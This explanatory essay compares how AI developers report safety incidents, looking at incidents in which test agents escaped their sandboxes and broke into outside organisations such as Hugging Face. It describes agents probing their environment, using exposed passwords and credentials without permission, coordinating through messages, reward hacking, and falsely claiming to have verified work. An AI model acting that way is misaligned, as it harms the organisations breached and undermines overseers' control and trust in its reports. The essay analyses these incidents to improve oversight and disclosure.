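OpenAI's report is much stronger on the timeline, with enough detail for readers to work out that a day passed between the restart of cyber tests and the next escape. It is weakest on why people made the decisions they did. In the section on changes made to incident response, OpenAI mostly describes what a new protocol "will" do, including when staff must escalate a warning, which was the step that failed in June.

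Anthropic's post is clearer about what the company did not do. It names three checks that could have prevented the break-ins or made them less likely: testing every route to the internet beforehand, watching logs in real time, and reviewing transcripts more thoroughly. But it gives no date for any single incident, so readers can't calculate how long each victim was exposed. The company described further changes at the end of August. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) lists a temporary halt in training, stronger security protocols and organisational changes.

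### Deadlines and protection in other industries

Under international aviation rules, investigators should send a preliminary report to the countries concerned within 30 days of an accident, and publish a final one within a year if possible. The investigation is meant to prevent future accidents, and courts decide liability separately. In the United States, pilots can also report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though not if it led to an accident or involved a crime.

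Software security has shorter deadlines. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Since 2025, it has also publicly announced that it has reported a flaw within about a week of doing so, without saying how the flaw works.

Google heard about Gemini's break-ins in late July, so 90 days would have run until late October, and Google was not late by that standard. But the 90 days are meant to protect users while a flaw is unfixed. Irregular says it had fixed the problem before Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July, so that reason for silence no longer applied.

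The comparison with aviation fails first because an accident during a test, unlike an airliner crash, can go unnoticed, as it did when one of Anthropic's models broke into a company. If a reporting deadline starts only when a company discovers an accident, as in the state laws, the company has an incentive not to look for one. Rules would also need to require developers to search their test logs at regular intervals.

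Aviation investigators can demand evidence, while OpenAI chose its investigators and agreed to a scope that excluded its own decisions. Security researchers can often publish without the software maker's permission, but Irregular, as a paid supplier, can't easily do so. A software company can usually fix a flaw permanently with an update, but closing one route out of a test doesn't remove a model's tendency to look for another, as Trajectory Labs found in October. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that Google heard about those results, but it isn't known whether Google has improved its protections.

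Protecting individuals from punishment carries over better to AI developers. The on-call staff who let OpenAI's test continue on 27 June made a mistake that many people might have made with the same information. If a company punishes such mistakes, employees have a reason not to report them. Anthropic says it follows a "blameless postmortem culture", which is sensible for its staff.

The company should not get the same protection, because the organisations that its models broke into may have legal claims against it. Those claims conflict with frank reporting, since a frank report can become evidence in a lawsuit. OpenAI had the security firm CrowdStrike work for its outside lawyers during the response, an arrangement that American companies often use to keep an investigation's findings confidential. Aviation handles this conflict by having a public investigator run the safety investigation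 separately from the court case, but AI has no equivalent investigator.

Developers could start publishing short early notices like Project Zero's now. Within a week of discovering an accident, a developer would name the model and the tester, say how many organisations the model had reached and whether the route it used had been closed, and publish the details later. Google could have published such a notice in early August without helping an attacker or naming a victim.

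## What public reports have achieved and where they fail

Writing a safety report takes skilled staff's time at the busiest point of a launch, so the report needs to be useful. Supporters claim four benefits: outsiders find errors, test methods spread between companies, governments and customers act on the findings, and companies behave better because they know people will read about them. The evidence is much stronger for the first two than for the last two.

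### What publication has changed

Outsiders do find errors. Barrett and colleagues cast doubt on a main premise of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming, using only what Google had published. When a company publishes its figures, readers can also correct its emphasis. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) called the model Sol "strong" at avoiding overwriting users' data, with a score slightly below its predecessor's. Sol scored 0.83 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88. If the scores are shares of tasks passed, failures rose from 12% to 17%, an increase of about 40%.

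It is harder to show that faults found by outsiders have any consequences. There is no documented case of a developer reversing its verdict on a model because a reader found an error in the report.

Methods have spread between companies. Scale could rebuild Anthropic's blackmail test because Anthropic had published it. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI also ran their own tests on each other's models, which OpenAI said would help keep challenging each company's models in new ways. Comparing methods is useful, as Anthropic pointed out, because designing these scenarios involves too many choices for one team to explore.

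Government testers use companies' publications too. NIST, the American standards agency, cites developers' accounts of reward hacking to explain why evaluators have to look for loopholes in their own tests. In reward hacking, a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. But Cotra, who often talks to researchers at AI companies, says these researchers read rivals' system cards for help with practical problems such as monitoring and find too little detail.

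Evidence that governments base decisions on public reports is thin. In June 2026 OpenAI showed the US government what GPT-5.6 could do before launching it, and the government asked the company to start with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) came out on the day of that limited launch, too late to have prompted the request. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, used OpenAI's published documents in its complaint under California's law, but this was a request for government action rather than a government decision.

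Customers have received plenty of advice based on these reports. NeuralTrust, a security company, told businesses that the most important security finding in the GPT-5.6 card was Sol's tendency to take unauthorised actions. NeuralTrust sells protection against such problems, so it has a commercial interest in the warning. VentureBeat used the results that Anthropic and OpenAI had exchanged to advise businesses on testing GPT-5. But there is no case on record of a customer rejecting a model or restricting its use because of a safety report.

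Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that public criticism changes what companies do. He says that many employees want to do the right thing and that companies fear losing staff they need. His recent examples include a draft law and the dismissal of three researchers, but these are weak evidence of what safety reports achieve.

Google's record is some evidence that scrutiny makes companies publish more. Fortune compared the missing Gemini 2.5 Pro model card with Google's promises, including a G7 code under which developers report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations. Google published its reports on Gemini 3 Pro and Argon much closer to launch. The criticism probably helped, but Google had promised the missing card before Fortune's article, and new laws gave it another reason to publish on time. It is also unclear whether scrutiny makes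 companies test their models better.

The best evidence that public reports change what developers do comes from an incident report. OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own test runs, as thezvi notes in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*. Anthropic found three break-ins and told the victims it could reach. Those organisations might never have found out without OpenAI's disclosure.

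### The GPT-5.6 report and the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI published the full GPT-5.6 card on 9 July 2026, two days before its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had already published the main findings in the preview card on 26 June.

| What OpenAI had reported | What happened in July |
|---|---|
| Sol went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, sometimes by getting around restrictions | Agents got out of a restricted test environment |
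| Sol once searched hidden files for credentials and copied them to another machine without permission | Agents used exposed passwords to break in |
| Sol and a smaller model, Terra, could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets alone | Agents broke into a company's production systems |
| Serious misconduct was rare in simulated staff work | Many agents joined the attack |

OpenAI had identified the right kind of misconduct. Before the model's general release, thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, described this misconduct as both a long-term danger and an immediate practical problem, and credited OpenAI with drawing attention to it. OpenAI's explanation also holds up well. It attributed the misconduct to the model's eagerness to finish the task and its habit of treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. OpenAI also found that instructions stressing persistence could make the problem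 worse, and advised users to supervise long coding tasks.

The reported rates were a much poorer guide. OpenAI later reported serious misconduct by Sol in 0.135% of replayed staff tasks. At that rate, a thousand agents working independently would produce one or two serious cases. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face left each other messages, so they were not independent. Some also faced impossible hacking tasks with their safeguards off. When OpenAI later tested Sol with improper instructions on a message board, Sol followed them 52% of the time.

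The attack does not clearly contradict the finding about well-defended targets, because some passwords were exposed and the agents could build on each other's discoveries. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) also reports that the most capable model behind the attack was still unreleased, so the GPT-5.6 card could not have covered that model's abilities.

OpenAI's own systems had already provided a warning. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* traces the misbehaviour back to 8 May, when a model in training could not open some Google Drive files. The model began probing its test environment and tried to hack the server that controlled its internet access. OpenAI was unaware of this for most of the next two months.

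By 5 July, OpenAI's incident responders knew that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. Four days later, OpenAI still repeated its main warning word for word in the card. The card's chapter on misconduct in internal use omits the server takeover. Its three examples are deleting the wrong virtual machines, falsely claiming to have verified an equation, and moving credentials without permission. The staff who wrote the card may not have known about the takeover, or a different model may have been responsible. But before publishing such a chapter, a company should ask its incident responders what they have seen.

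OpenAI identified the type of misconduct and what makes it worse, as readers could expect. Nobody could fairly have expected it to predict the victim or the date. Readers also needed to know how often agents misbehave when the task is impossible, the safeguards are off and the agents can talk to each other, but they could not learn that from a rate measured in simulated office work.

OpenAI makes some forecasts that it can later check. It replayed past ChatGPT conversations with Sol and predicted that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. It tested the method by simulating GPT-5.5, which was already in use, and comparing the results with real conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for banned content and 1.5 for misbehaviour such as misreporting work. With an error factor of 1.5, a simulated rate of 10 per 100,000 would correspond to a real rate of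 about 7 or 15.

OpenAI could not check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed its method too much. If a company ran its old method once more alongside the new one, readers could see whether its last forecasts had been right.

### The Argon report and the Trajectory Labs runs

Google reported that Argon overreached less than before, which thezvi explains as meaning that it was less inclined to persist with impossible tasks. A week after Argon's general release, Trajectory Labs gave about 40 agents an impossible task, and the agents tried to break into Epoch AI's website. They made more than 200 attempts to reach Epoch's private test logs. TecnoAndroid reports that the model's built-in safeguards were on and that nobody had told the agents to break in or pose as employees.

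Both accounts can be true. Google reported an improvement, but that doesn't show how much overreach remains. If an older model pressed on with 40% of impossible tasks and its successor with 20%, Google could truthfully report that it had halved the rate, but about eight out of 40 agents would still press on.

The two tests also measured different conduct. Trajectory Labs repeatedly ordered its agents never to give up, so they were following instructions when they continued, and their misconduct was in the methods they used. A model could abandon impossible tasks more readily in general and still use forbidden methods when a user insists on a result. Someone would also have to repeat the runs with an earlier Gemini model to learn whether Argon is better or worse.

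In July, OpenAI warned about instructions that stress persistence. That warning would have prepared readers for these runs better than Google's statement that overreach was down, although it concerned a different company's model. Google could not have foreseen that testers would run 40 such agents on the internet. But people do tell agents to keep trying, so readers could fairly expect a separate figure for how often Argon breaks rules when given such instructions.

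### Tests that cover every company's models

Outsiders can check companies' claims by running the same tests on all their models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026, according to Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks. The table gives results reported by iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.

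| Test | Some of the lowest rates | Some of the highest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, 25 scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%; Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 4.1% | Grok 4.7 50.9%; Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| Prompt injection, within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%; Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% | Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7%; Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% |

Companies' own reports rarely cover such a wide range. They mostly compare a model with its predecessors. Google, for example, compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash in parts of its report, but a model could cheat much less than 3.8 Flash and still cheat often.

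The tracker also supports Google's finding that Argon resists injected instructions, which it followed in 0.7% of cases in Google's own tests. Gray Swan used different attacks and counted a success if any of 15 attacks worked, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but both indicate strong resistance.

The reward hacking test has only 25 scenarios, so small differences mean little. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, which is more than the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models. The gap between those three and Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash is too large for one scenario to explain. It would take at least 12. The order also changes from one risk to another, so an overall ranking of companies would hide these differences.

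Gray Swan, a security company, also stands to gain from evidence that models are vulnerable. It says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, which makes some of the models Gray Swan ranks. Nvidia's Nemotron did worst on prompt injection, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind co-sponsored an earlier Gray Swan contest for attackers, with a prize pool of $171,800. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. All this is a good reason for someone without such ties to repeat the tests, though it doesn't show that the results are wrong.

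Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top". But companies could improve their scores by training for these benchmarks, which would make the scores less informative. A public tracker also doesn't cover models that companies keep to themselves, such as the most capable model behind the Hugging Face attack.

### Criticisms of public reporting

**Companies choose what to show.** Developers run most of the tests, choose the sections and write the conclusions. The 2019 paper that proposed model cards conceded that a card's usefulness "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself", as The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026) points out. Companies do publish some unwelcome results. OpenAI, for example, reported that Sol overstepped its instructions more than GPT-5.5 and was better at controlling what its written reasoning revealed. Readers can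 also catch some selective reporting, as thezvi did with Google's changing comparisons. But they can't catch the omission of a result they don't know exists, so the criticism largely stands where no law or outside tester chooses the topics.

**Readers can't verify the results.** Outsiders can repeat some tests once a model is public, but by then people are already using it. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that independent testers used to get about five weeks before launch and now sometimes get as little as five days.

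In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. Its partners, including Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the non-profit OpenMined, test a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential questions inside a cryptographically protected environment, so that nobody can later use the questions to improve a model's score. Google started with one of its smaller models, though, and readers still have to trust that the hidden questions are good.

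**Verdicts rest on private judgement.** In its Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind called its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is little historical data. No formula can remove that uncertainty, and a fixed pass mark could make the estimates look more precise than they are. This justifies using judgement, but not keeping the reasons private. If Google DeepMind published its estimated range and main assumptions, outsiders could at least see which assumption would have to change to alter the verdict.

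**Companies that disclose problems can get worse press than those that stay silent.** Reporting a break-in gives journalists a story and may make silent competitors look safer. In his post on the summer's incidents, thezvi argues that people still have to react to bad news but should make sure companies are "better off sharing more rather than less information". He adds that a company deserves no credit for a disclosure it was forced to make. Google avoided August's criticism by staying silent about Gemini's break-ins, but when a newspaper revealed them, it had to answer for both the break-ins and its silence. Companies can therefore face criticism for staying silent, but only if someone finds out what they withheld. Holding every company to the same reporting rules and testing every model would reduce the advantage of staying silent.

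**Readers can mistake a detailed report for evidence that a model is safe.** The AI Downside warns that a model card looks like an official certificate when it is closer to a manufacturer's brochure. OpenAI's GPT-5 card, for example, mentions more than 5,000 hours of testing by over 400 outside experts, and OpenAI spent 700,000 hours of computing time searching for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards. These figures measure effort, but a reader could easily take them for results. Such details help readers assess the tests, so developers would do better to keep them and state next to each figure what the testers found and what they could still have missed.

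### Public evidence or audits first

The debate about outside evaluators has concentrated on checking whether companies keep their promises. In September 2026, Cotra argued that this puts "the cart before the horse". She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, on which METR, whose report on the Hugging Face attack she worked on, also does research. Her argument runs as follows:

1. An auditor can verify a claim only if it is precise enough to be false.
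2. Companies' claims about loss of control are mostly too vague for that, and no company's claims cover all the important questions.
3. Researchers have no settled way to measure the risk, so they can't yet say what an adequate safety practice would be.
4. Companies and outside investigators should therefore first produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible.
5. The industry can then develop shared standards, which somebody can enforce.

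Cotra gives three reasons for making the evidence public. Rival companies need enough detail to try each other's methods, and social and legal obstacles make it hard to share that detail privately. Scientists outside the companies would suffer from a catastrophe but have much less to gain from faster development, so they would probably weigh safety against speed differently. Publication also lets people judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

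She accepts that some details have to stay private. METR described its methods in the Hugging Face report but did not publish its prompts or code. Readers still have to trust investigators to be honest, but they shouldn't also have to trust the investigators' scientific judgement.

Many promises are already precise enough to audit, which is the best answer to Cotra. Even without a theory of loss of control, an auditor can check whether a company tested the version it released, kept its test environment sealed or escalated an alarm. OpenAI staff saw an alarm on 27 June and let the test continue. An auditor with access to internal logs and messages might have found that weakness early, while outsiders learned about it only after the attack. Some of the evidence is too sensitive to publish, and some tests lose their value once developers can train on them. If audits had to wait for full publication,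 companies could delay both.

This answer works for checking whether a company follows its procedures, but not for Cotra's main concern, which is whether those procedures are good enough. A company can follow every rule it has written and still be unsafe if the rules are weak. Auditors could start checking procedures immediately, as Illinois will require from 2028, provided they certify only that a company kept its rules. Whether the rules are good enough is a scientific question, and outside scientists can't help answer it without seeing the evidence.
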